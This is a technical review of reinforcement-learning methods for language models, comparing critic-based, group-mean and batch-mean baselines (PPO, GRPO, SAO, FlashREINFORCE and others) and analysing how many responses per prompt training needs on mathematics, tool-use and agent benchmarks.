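PPO beat both group methods on both models while using only one response per prompt. It scored 0.9 points below POISE on Qwen3-4B and 0.6 below on OLMo-3-7B. The entire gap on Qwen3-4B comes from the two logic benchmarks, and PPO is slightly ahead on the other 15. The gap on OLMo-3-7B comes from the two science benchmarks. The stronger argument for POISE is that it reaches these scores without storing and training a second large model.

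Choi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions that a program can check. On IFBench, which tests kinds of instruction absent from training, POISE scored 39.7%, DAPO 37.7% and RLOO 35.0%. They leave open whether a probe could predict the graded, noisier scores from a judge or reward model, as it would have to in preference training.

### SAO: one attempt per task for agents

Groups are especially awkward for agents, which use tools over many turns to complete a task. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that waiting for a group causes more delay and staleness in such tasks, and that a live environment may allow only one attempt. For example, a user who asks an assistant to fix a bug will not repeat the request so that the trainer can compare results.

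Their method, SAO, trains on each attempt as soon as it is complete and relies on a critic for the baseline. They changed the usual critic in several ways:

- They pretrain it on a large set of examples before reinforcement learning begins, because an untrained critic gives useless baselines.
- They update it twice for every policy update, so that it keeps up with the changing policy.
- They freeze its attention layers, where they found the most unstable gradients, and train the remaining layers.
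- They skip the text that tools return. The policy didn't write that text, so SAO compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next.

SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. In the mathematics runs, it drops tokens whose current probability is below 0.7 times or above 6 times the original. Hou and colleagues gave GRPO the same rule, which makes for a fairer comparison. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on batches of 128 attempts, either one at each of 128 tasks or eight at each of 16. The first four columns are mathematics with Python, and SWE-Bench Verified asks the model to fix bugs in real software:

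| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with the token rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row shows the last scores before the collapse. On the mathematics benchmarks, the token rule raised GRPO's average by 11.9 points, and SAO scored another 4.0 points higher. Most of the gap between SAO and plain GRPO therefore comes from the token rule, not from the number of responses per prompt. SAO pulled ahead of GRPO with the token rule only after about 400 steps. The 2.8-point difference on SWE-Bench Verified is 14 tasks out of 500, which could be chance. Both methods used equal batches, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain and update the critic.

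Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the mean of the last eight rewards on the same prompt. That version scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, close to the starting model's 80.4% and 53.3%. They take this as evidence against stored success rates in general, including SPO. But their version lacked SPO's initial estimates and adjustable forgetting, so the result is weak evidence against SPO.

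One experiment by Hou and colleagues is closer to training on human preferences. A language-model judge rewarded good writing in a particular style, which changed during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a version whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models or to human-preference training without agents. They also report that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

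### What happens without a pretrained critic

The pretrained critic is not public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, reproduced SAO without it. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps and tested it on the 90 problems from three years of AIME. Without tools, SAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 points at step 100, 11.1 at step 200 and 1.7 at step 500. With a Python tool, SAO trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500, a difference of little more than one problem.

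Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. They measured its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess and negative for predictions worse than a constant guess. When policy training began at step 10, it was about −3 without tools and −5 with them. At −3, subtracting the critic's predictions makes the variance four times as large as subtracting a constant would. The critic became better than a constant after 30 to 40 steps. The explanation fits the results with tools, where the deficit appeared at once. But on mathematics without tools, GRPO pulled ahead only after about step 50, when the critic was already useful, so something else must have contributed.

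One remedy is to start training with a group of responses per prompt, using the group's mean reward as the baseline while the critic learns, and then switch to one response per prompt. With this change, the method caught up with or passed GRPO early in training, and its later results also improved.

*V0.5* (2026) describes another way to avoid a cold start. A general-purpose value model infers a policy's current ability from examples in its input, so it doesn't have to be trained alongside that policy. The value model makes systematic errors on unfamiliar prompts, so *V0.5* uses its prediction as a starting point and combines it with a few sampled rewards. The errors make the gradient noisier but don't bias it as long as the prediction is independent of the response.

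### Giving the critic the answer

A critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues tested such "privileged" critics in *LE CRITIQUE*. The extra information must not depend on what the policy writes next. The critic can therefore use a reference answer, or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. It can't use the rest of the current response or that response's reward, for the same reason that POISE can't take a baseline from the response it scores.

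They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task and compared the privileged critic with an ordinary critic and with the group mean:

| Task | K | Extra information | Training reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym puzzles | 1 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary |
| Reasoning Gym puzzles | 8 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary, group mean |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's inputs or outputs) | 4 | Three other responses and their rewards | Privileged, group mean, ordinary |
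| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged, group mean, ordinary |

Privileged information helped most in Sudoku. A critic given the solution only has to compare two grids to predict whether a half-filled grid is still solvable, while a critic without it has to solve much of the puzzle first. A critic is not always the better choice, since the ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on two of the three tasks.

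These experiments change the baseline but keep K the same. *LE CRITIQUE* doesn't show that one response with a privileged critic can replace a group, because its only run with one response per prompt has no group method to compare against. The critic runs also used more hardware. On the puzzles at K = 8, they used four eight-GPU machines, while the group-mean runs used two. On the other tasks, the group-mean runs used three or four machines, and the critic runs used two more.

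Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that larger groups would have changed the ranking. At a 50% success rate, a leave-one-out baseline has a standard error of √(0.25/(K − 1)), which is 0.19 for K = 8 and 0.13 for K = 16. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 therefore improves the baseline modestly but halves the number of prompts. By the variance formulas, it lowers the within-prompt noise by only about 7%. They have not tested this argument with larger groups.

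They also mixed the leave-one-out mean with an ordinary critic's prediction, using the weights that best predicted rewards in earlier batches. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but it fell short of the group mean on Sudoku and still requires sampling a group of responses.

### Critics help most in small batches

Averaging over more responses reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. A critic with λ below 1 has less noise and more bias than a group mean, so a large enough batch should favour the group. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this through the cosine of the angle between an estimated gradient and the true one. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B responses, its expected value is roughly

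c / √(1 + ν/B),

where c is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient, and ν is the noise of a single response relative to the squared length of that average. Suppose a critic has c = 0.9 and ν = 500, and a group mean has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 256 responses per batch, the critic's cosine is 0.52 and the group's is 0.34. With 16,384, the critic's is 0.89 and the group's is 0.94.

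Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic once batches reached 1,024 responses. The PPO version that relied least on its critic had lost its lead over GRPO by 256 responses, and the two were still tied at 4,096. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led at 512 responses and tied with GRPO at 2,048, but each setting had only one training run. SAO's lead over GRPO was measured in batches of 128, so a group method might have caught up in larger ones.

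When GRPO performed as well as PPO, it needed less compute because it had no critic to train. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth the extra compute mainly when the budget allows only small batches.

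## One response with the batch average as baseline

The simplest baseline for a single response is the average reward of its batch, in which every response answers a different prompt. It needs neither a critic nor a second response to the same prompt, but it is the same for easy and hard problems. Apart from the preference results already described, the evidence for it comes from mathematics, puzzles, tool use and household tasks with verifiable rewards.

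### REINFORCE++

In REINFORCE++, the current model writes one response to each prompt. Each token starts with a raw advantage A, which is the reward of the response minus β times the KL penalty on that token and all later ones. The method then rescales every A in the batch:

A_norm = (A − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

A PPO-style update with clipping follows.

Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage is biased and argue for using the whole batch on the grounds that the bias vanishes as the number of rewards grows. But the proof assumes that all the rewards have the same true mean, which holds for a group of responses to one prompt but not for a batch of different prompts. Even with a very large batch, the baseline is far from the success rates of the easiest and hardest prompts, and this error adds noise to the gradient estimate.

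They also advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with this method instead of 0 and 1. Without a KL penalty, the choice makes no difference, because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. With a penalty, switching to −1 and 1 has the same effect as halving β, so the advice may amount to using a weaker penalty.

For reasoning and tool use, Hu and colleagues recommend a variant that draws several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. On five mathematics competitions with a Python tool, it averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

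They also tested the batch mean itself on reasoning, but again with several responses per prompt. On logic puzzles it averaged 62.1%, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. When they trained on only 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems and 0.0% on the next year's, while the batch-mean method reached 71.0% and 2.5%. These results compare normalisation methods and don't show that one response per prompt is enough for reasoning.

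### FlashREINFORCE and batch centring

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that attempt at NVIDIA in *FlashREINFORCE*. Jian Hu is the first author of both papers. Their system is asynchronous, and each update uses the next 128 responses to finish (64 in one experiment), without waiting for complete groups.

The advantage is the reward minus the batch mean, with no division by the standard deviation and no KL penalty. If 32 of 128 responses are right, the mean is 0.25. Each right response gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the advantages total +24 for right responses and −24 for wrong ones. These totals balance at any success rate.

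The system uses each batch for one update and then discards it. The alternative is to collect 512 responses from one version of the model and split them across four successive updates, but the last three updates then use responses from an earlier version of the model. With equal numbers of responses and updates, fresh batches reached 28.5% on three mathematics benchmarks and split batches reached 26.8%.

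### Rejecting responses that have drifted

Asynchronous training updates a model on responses generated by an earlier version of it. FlashREINFORCE trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a policy lag of about four, and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight.

Staleness also changes the baseline's effect. If an older model μ wrote the response, the baseline contributes −b · E_μ(∇log π) to the average update. This equals b times the gradient of KL(μ ‖ π), which is zero when μ and π are the same. When they differ, a positive baseline pushes π away from μ. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) treats the baseline as a setting to tune because it controls the balance between rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones. Weaker penalties can help when the data is old.

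FlashREINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio π/μ, the token's current probability divided by its probability under the older model that generated it. This makes the baseline term average to zero again at every position. The ratio can't correct for the text before the token, which also comes from the older model and which the current model might rarely produce. Multiplying by the ratios of all the earlier tokens would correct for this too, but such products vary enormously over a long response.

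FlashREINFORCE instead drops any response on which the model has changed too much. For each token, let p be its probability under the older model and q its probability now. The drift is

d = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the system rejects the whole response if the average of d over its tokens exceeds a threshold δ. A token that has gone from 50% to 60% has a drift of 0.020. With δ at 0.005, a response in which one token in five has moved that far stays in the batch if the others haven't changed. At one token in four, the system rejects it.

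The theoretical support for the rule is loose. Hu, Zhang and colleagues show that the error left by the token ratios is at most A_max · T² · κ, where A_max is the largest advantage, T the number of tokens and κ the worst-case average drift. They measured a drift of about 0.0007, so for a response of 1,000 tokens the bound is at least 700 times the largest advantage, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound also grows with the square of the response length, while δ is the same for all lengths. And d can miss drift entirely, because probability can move between tokens that the response doesn't contain.

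The case for the rule rests on experiments. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, runs with and without it scored 30.8% and 30.7% on two years of the AIME competition after almost 4,000 updates. The comparison uses one pair of runs, but after update 5,000 the run with the rule led at all seven evaluations, by an average of 1.9 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues highlight the largest gap, 33.7% against 30.6%. In a different model, a threshold of 0.003 rejected only 0.13% of responses, about one every six batches, so the rule probably works by removing rare extreme cases.

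Applying the same threshold to single tokens made training collapse by update 1,237, and accuracy on AMC23, another competition, fell from 51.9% to 26.3%. The run that rejected whole responses was stable for 2,160 updates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues explain that a dropped token still affects the text after it. This can't be a general objection to dropping tokens, since SAO, the critic-based method for agents, does so successfully with a different measure of change.

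### Why the loss is averaged within each response

A wrong answer's negative advantage applies to every token in it, so long wrong answers can dominate an update. Suppose the loss averages over all tokens in the batch. A response with T_i tokens then has a weight of T_i / ΣT_j. The advantages A_i sum to zero, but their weighted sum is

Σ A_i T_i / Σ T_i = Cov(R, T) / T̄,

where T̄ is the mean length and Cov(R, T) is the covariance of reward and length. To derive this, write T_i as T̄ + (T_i − T̄). The first part contributes T̄ · ΣA_i, which is zero, and the second contributes B times the covariance. The denominator is B · T̄.

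If half the answers are right and have 1,000 tokens, and half are wrong and have 3,000, the covariance is −500 and the mean length is 2,000. The weights therefore sum to −500/2,000 = −0.25, because right answers contribute a quarter of the tokens at +0.5 and wrong answers contribute three quarters at −0.5. A group mean largely avoids this imbalance when responses to the same prompt have similar lengths, because the advantages then balance within each prompt.

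FlashREINFORCE averages the loss within each response, then across responses. Every response has a weight of 1/B, so the weighted advantages sum to zero again.

However, dividing by the response length T changes the objective, because the expected update becomes the gradient of the average of (R − b)/T, with b held fixed. At b = 0.5, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens counts as −0.0005 and one of 3,000 tokens as −0.00017. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Averaging over all tokens in a large batch of fresh responses has no such effect, since the divisor hardly depends on any one response. The surplus of negative weight is noise rather than bias, although repeated penalties may still push probability towards tokens the model would rarely write.

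AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the documentation of a system for training web agents, recommends the opposite for this reason, and the system divides by a constant instead of averaging within each attempt. Its failed attempts average 12.5 steps and its successful ones 5.1, so averaging within each attempt would weaken the penalty on each token of a failure by a factor of about 2.4. According to the documentation, the model would then drift towards longer attempts.

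Each group of developers thus blames the other's rule for overlong responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues have the more direct test. They took a 7-billion-parameter model after 900 updates of tool-use training and continued it under both rules for about 150 more:

| Loss | Training reward | Mean length in tokens | Tool calls per response | Responses at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.430 | 2,573 | 3.87 | 18.8% |
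| Averaged within responses | 0.477 | 2,518 | 4.01 | 17.2% |
| Averaged over tokens | 0.403 | 3,947 | 2.18 | 45.3% |

Truncation may have made the problem worse. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer and so gets no reward, which strengthens the negative covariance between reward and length and increases the imbalance. The comparison covers only one pair of runs on one task, but the difference is too large to ignore. In the 6,000-update run, where the loss also averaged within responses, responses got shorter.

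Another remedy, which they didn't test, is to keep averaging over tokens but use SPO++'s length-weighted mean as the baseline. In the example, that mean is 0.25, so the quarter of the tokens in right answers get a weight of +0.75 and the three quarters in wrong answers get −0.25. The weights sum to zero, and the objective doesn't change.

### 128 prompts once or 32 prompts four times

Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared the batch mean with a group mean by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B twice, with 128 responses per update each time. One run drew a single response to each of 128 problems and subtracted the batch mean. The other drew four responses to each of 32 problems and subtracted the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Both runs used the same training problems, loss, rejection rule and policy lag of about four, which removes most of the confounds in other comparisons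 of one response per problem with several.

Both runs were evaluated 30 times over about 3,900 updates, on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 with 32 attempts at each. Over all 30 evaluations, the batch-mean run was ahead by an average of 0.43 points. Over the last seven, the group-mean run was ahead by 0.22. A run's accuracy typically changes by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so neither lead is good evidence that one baseline is better. With one run per method, the test can't rule out a real difference of about a point, but it does rule out a large loss from sampling one response per prompt instead of a group.

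The training problems favoured the batch mean, though. All 1,460 came from a set that the initial model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. If the success rates were spread evenly over that range, the batch-mean formula gives a within-prompt noise of 1.14 times the minimum, against 1.33 for a leave-one-out group of four. The group mean here includes the response's own reward, but that only rescales the update. The batch mean should therefore be about 15% less noisy, even before counting its wider coverage of problems, so a tie on these problems is no better a result for the batch mean than the formula predicts.

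Success rates also change during training. The model generated about 350 responses to each problem in each run, and it must have learned to solve many of the problems reliably. If half reached 95% while the rest stayed evenly spread from 20% to 80%, the batch mean's multiplier would rise to 1.49, worse than the group mean's 1.33. This would fit the group mean's slight lead at the end, if that lead is real.

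The batch mean would be a much worse baseline on a less selective dataset. If the model never solves a third of the problems, always solves another third, and has success rates spread evenly from 20% to 80% on the rest, the multiplier is 3.4. One response per prompt would then match a group of four only if the disagreement between prompts, D, were about 70% of the within-prompt noise W₀. Nobody has run the 128 × 1 test on data like this.

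An older result instead favors several responses per question. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), PPO with 8,192 responses per batch was more accurate with eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, or four to each of 2,048, than with one to each of 8,192. That test used a different algorithm and much larger batches, which have less noise to reduce by covering more questions.

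### Comparisons with other methods

FlashREINFORCE's other results look better, but those experiments change several things at once. With a Python tool and 128 responses per update, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with FlashREINFORCE averaged 37.0% on three mathematics benchmarks after 600 updates. With GRPO, which used four responses per prompt, the model averaged 30.3% and had stopped using the tool. For Qwen3-30B-A3B after 800 updates, the averages were 67.1% with FlashREINFORCE and 60.3% with GRPO.

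In the 30-billion-parameter comparison, FlashREINFORCE ran at a lag of about eight and GRPO at about one. The smaller lag should have helped GRPO, so staleness doesn't explain the gap. But GRPO also divided by the group's standard deviation, clipped its updates and had no rejection rule, and its accuracy dropped sharply twice before recovering. The gap disappeared in the 128 × 1 test, where the group method used the same loss as FlashREINFORCE, so the loss is a more likely cause than the number of responses per prompt. The rejection rule alone doesn't explain the gap, because FlashREINFORCE without the rule still averaged 64.0% after 1,000 updates.

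Hu, Zhang and colleagues compare their results on a smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with scores from *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used different training software. FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0% over five benchmarks after 256,000 responses. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt averaged 36.3% after 512,000, and Wu and colleagues' one-response method averaged 35.3%.

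FlashREINFORCE did use half as many responses as the other methods, but it made twice as many updates (2,000 of 128 responses each, against 1,000 of 512). Its entire lead over GRPO also comes from OlympiadBench, where it scored 34.5% and GRPO scored 24.9%. On the other four benchmarks, GRPO is slightly ahead, at 39.1% against 38.8%. A difference in how the two teams check answers could explain why the large gap appears on only one benchmark.

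On ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, FlashREINFORCE succeeded at 96.5% of unseen tasks, Wu and colleagues' method at 86.3%, and GRPO with eight attempts per task at 76.8%. The first two use one attempt per task, so at least half of FlashREINFORCE's lead over GRPO comes from something other than the number of attempts.

### Is the batch mean unstable?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, instead recommend subtracting the group mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation and averaging the loss over tokens. They found that normalising within groups worked at every reward scale they tried, while normalising over the batch gave steadier gains only when rewards had a larger scale. Dividing by the standard deviation should cancel the effect of scale, so some other part of the set-up, or chance, must have played a role.

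Hu, Zhang and colleagues cite this study as reporting that batch means are unstable. They attribute the instability to combining a batch mean with a loss averaged over tokens, and say the same baseline is stable when the loss is averaged within each response. The covariance formula gives a reason to expect this, and the run with 45.3% truncation is an example of it.

The reply would be stronger if Hu, Zhang and colleagues had also reported a run on the same tool-use task with a group-mean baseline and a loss averaged over tokens. They trained with a batch mean under both losses, but with a group mean only under the loss that averages within responses. If the missing run also produced overlong responses, the loss alone would be the cause, but if it stayed stable, as Liu and colleagues' recommendation suggests it would, the cause would be the combination of that loss with the batch mean.

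### What responses to one prompt have in common

Besides supplying a baseline, a group of responses to the same prompt may keep the update from penalising useful steps in wrong solutions. Suppose four solutions to a geometry problem all start by drawing the same useful line, and only one reaches the right answer. With a group mean as baseline, the correct solution has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. These sum to zero over the shared opening, so the update neither reinforces nor penalises the useful step. With one response per prompt and a batch mean of 0.5, the whole text of a wrong solution gets an advantage of −0.5, including the useful line, and there is no other solution to the same problem to offset the penalty.

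Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, studied this effect token by token. To first order, an update changes the log-probability of token j by an amount proportional to

Σ_k A_k · ⟨g_j, g_k⟩,

where the sum runs over all tokens in the batch, g_k is the gradient of token k's log-probability, and the angle brackets denote the overlap (inner product) of two gradients. A token's probability thus depends on other tokens' advantages as well as its own. Using only the gradient of the model's last layer, Cheng and colleagues show that the overlap is large mainly when two positions have the same token and the model was unsure at both. For identical tokens with probabilities p and q, it is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − q). That is 0.25 when both are 50%, and 0.0025 when both are 95%.

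Their measurements support this. In GRPO training, the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their response's advantage. This mostly stopped when they trained on right answers alone. Removing uncertain tokens identical to a given token from an update lowered that token's probability 75% of the time, compared with 50% when they removed random tokens. The tokens that GRPO made more probable tended to lead to right answers more often than those it made less probable, even within wrong responses.

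Cheng and colleagues also argue that cancellation reduces variance, in an idealised case where the gradients of any two responses to a prompt have the same positive overlap. Fresh responses can't have a positive overlap on average, because each response's ∇log π averages to zero, and so the overlap between two independent responses does too. In the toy case from the first section, where the right answer has probability 0.2, two responses agree 68% of the time, and their overlaps contribute +0.0512 to the average. The other 32% of the time they disagree, and their overlap of −0.16 contributes −0.0512. The formulas for a group's baseline already include any reduction in variance from the group.

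Sampling one response per prompt instead of a group doesn't bias what the model learns about steps that right and wrong answers share, because undeserved penalties and rewards average out over many responses. Each update is noisier, however, and a long run of unlucky ones might do lasting damage. In a batch of different prompts, the penalties and rewards for formatting and stock phrases still largely offset each other, because these occur in right and wrong answers to all kinds of problems. Those for steps specific to one problem no longer cancel within the batch.

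### Filtering the penalties

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that the main purpose of a group is to prevent "false penalties" on wrong responses, and that estimating a baseline is only part of its purpose. Their method, negative token filtering, exempts some tokens in wrong answers from the penalty so that a model can be trained on one response per prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe the exempt tokens as those with high probability. The rationale is that high-probability steps are probably sound, and the mistake is more likely to be in a lower-probability step. Wu and colleagues report that the method performs comparably to group methods on reasoning and better on agent tasks, consistent with their scores above.

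A drawback of the filter is that it removes penalties but not the matching rewards. Suppose the model writes a certain phrase 90% of the time, the phrase has no effect on the answer, and half the answers are right. Rewards of +0.5 and penalties of −0.5 on the phrase would normally cancel on average, but the filter removes the penalties, so the phrase becomes more and more frequent. The same would happen to an error the model makes with high probability if the error doesn't always make the answer wrong.

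It also does not fit well with the findings of Cheng and colleagues. If cancellation occurs mainly between uncertain tokens, those tokens lose the most when the group is removed, and the filter does not protect them. The benefit may come from the large number of confident tokens in a long response, each with a small unfair penalty.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) weakens the penalty on tokens whose suppression would most reduce the probability of the right answers to the same prompt. This targets the harm directly, but it needs those right answers, so it can't work with one response per prompt. *TTPO* (2026) penalises only half the tokens in wrong responses, favouring those that were improbable at points where the model was otherwise confident. It needs a filter like this because it applies GRPO's update only to wrong responses,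 so there are no updates from right responses to offset the penalties.

FlashREINFORCE trains stably without any filter, so filtering isn't necessary for one-response training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried it as an option, ranking the tokens of wrong answers by entropy and penalising only the most uncertain ones. In a set of failed computer-terminal tasks, 72% of the places that annotators marked as the cause of failure were in the most uncertain fifth of the response. In tool-use training, the share of tokens that they penalised made a large difference:

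| Tokens penalised in wrong answers | Best mean accuracy | Tool calls per response, updates 601–700 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| Most uncertain 90% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| None | 13.1% | 0.00 |

Exempting a tenth of the tokens helped a little, and on mathematics without tools it raised the best average from 37.1% to 37.9%. Both gains come from comparing the best checkpoint of one run with the best of another, which exaggerates small differences. Exempting most of the tokens stopped the model from using the tool.

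In a separate ablation, the model with batch centring scored 36.2% after 700 updates. A model that learned only from right answers, with no penalties for wrong ones, scored 9.8% and made no tool calls. This is equivalent to REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, so in theory the baseline should affect only the noise. But FlashREINFORCE also divides by length, so without penalties its objective becomes the average of R/T, and a right answer of 500 tokens counts twice as much as one of 1,000. A model can raise that average by answering without the tool, which might explain part of the collapse.

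## Experiments that vary the number of responses per prompt

The test of 128 prompts with one response each against 32 prompts with four each found no clear difference, but it covered only one small model and one batch size. Other studies compare group sizes from 2 to 2,048, and their recommendations range from pairs to groups of several hundred. None of them includes a single response per prompt. All use verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics, rather than human preferences.

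### Groups with identical rewards

With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the chance that a group's rewards all agree, so that it teaches the model nothing, is p^K + (1 − p)^K:

| Success rate | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 82% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% (or 99%) | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

When k of the K responses are right, subtracting the group mean gives the update

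σ² · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋), with σ² = k(K − k)/K².

Here ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ are the averages of ∇log π over the right and the wrong responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes the three methods as different ways of treating σ. In each method, a group split evenly between right and wrong responses produces the largest update.

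The table makes small groups look more wasteful than they are. Suppose a model writes sixteen responses to prompts it solves 10% of the time. If the responses are split into eight pairs, an average of 1.44 pairs have one right and one wrong answer, and each of those right answers gets a leave-one-out advantage of 1. In one group of sixteen, the advantages of the right answers also add up to 1.44 on average. The expected update is the same, but with pairs it comes from fewer responses with larger advantages, so it is noisier. The factor K/(K − 1) in the variance formulas already accounts for this extra noise. Silent groups also take less compute than the others, since the software can skip their backward pass.

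### Two responses against sixteen

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) argues that GRPO works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, much as DPO contrasts preferred and rejected responses, and that an accurate baseline matters less. Two responses per prompt are enough for a contrast, and when their rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO is exactly RLOO.

Their proof that the contrast reduces variance assumes that the gradients of a right and a wrong response are positively correlated. Independently sampled responses don't meet this condition, the same problem that Cheng and colleagues' variance argument has. The case for pairs therefore depends on the experiments.

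These trained three models for ten passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, either from the MATH dataset or from a subset of DAPO. Each update used 512 responses, from 256 problems with two responses each or from 32 problems with sixteen. The accuracies below are averages over five benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | Training set | Before, % | K = 2, % | K = 16, % | Hours, K = 2 | Hours, K = 16 |
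|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes performance the models already had before training. Averaged over the table, pairs added 15.9 points and groups of sixteen added 17.0, so pairs kept about 94% of the improvement.

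It is less clear that the saving comes from the group size. Each update used the same number of responses, so a batch of pairs held eight times as many prompts as a batch of groups of sixteen. Both methods went through the same problems ten times, so the runs with pairs made about 290 updates and the runs with groups of sixteen made about 2,300. To compensate, the runs with pairs used a learning rate eight times as high, in proportion to the number of prompts per batch. If the learning rate had been scaled by the number of responses instead, it would have stayed the same. Groups of sixteen might also have come close to their final accuracy in an eighth of the time at the higher learning rate, but the table includes no such run.

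Pairs may work less well on hard problems, where right answers are rare. Wu and colleagues point out that for a fixed total number of responses, spreading them over many updates doesn't lower the chance of finding a right answer, and may raise it because the model improves along the way. Their main comparison, however, gave each problem 20 responses with pairs and 160 with groups of sixteen. If the model's success rate on a problem stays at 1%, the chance of seeing a right answer is 18% with 20 responses and 80% with 160. The benchmark results don't settle whether having fewer responses hurt performance. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts when trained with pairs, against 56.4% with groups of sixteen, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 4.6 points higher with pairs.

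In a longer run on MATH, they discarded pairs in which both responses received the same reward and sampled new ones, as DAPO does. This version scored higher than groups of 16 and took less time. They also compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 without dividing by the standard deviation, again with the same number of passes through the data. The learning curves had similar shapes, and runs that generated more responses reached higher training rewards.

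### How the best group size depends on the budget

*IsoCompute Playbook* covers a much wider range of budgets. Its experiments took about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and used three base models, with most of the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The aim was to find the values of N, K and M that give the highest validation reward for each budget of N × K × M responses, where M is the number of updates. N ranges from 32 to 1,024 and K from 8 to 2,048.

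The training problems come from the mathematics part of GURU. The base model solves the 6,000 easy problems between 30% and 60% of the time, and the 5,000 hard ones at most about 6% of the time. Training uses GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation, and the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. On easy problems, training needed a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output to keep the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers. On hard problems, both terms made training unstable, so those runs used neither.

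With 32 problems per update, the model improved fastest at first with small groups, but levelled off early. It kept improving for longer with larger groups, so the best K rose with the budget, up to a limit. On easy problems, groups of 512 remained the best at the largest budgets, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On hard problems the limit was lower, and training with groups of 512 ended with a lower reward than training with smaller ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* attributes this to large groups using many responses on problems the model still can't solve, when more frequent updates on the solvable ones would help more.

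This sweep changes the batch size as well as the group size. With N fixed at 32, going from K = 8 to K = 512 raises the batch from 256 responses to 16,384, so the same total number of responses allows only one sixty-fourth as many updates. The finding could therefore mean that longer runs need larger batches, however they are split between prompts and responses per prompt. This is plausible because the remaining gradient shrinks relative to its noise as the model improves, so each update has to average over more responses.

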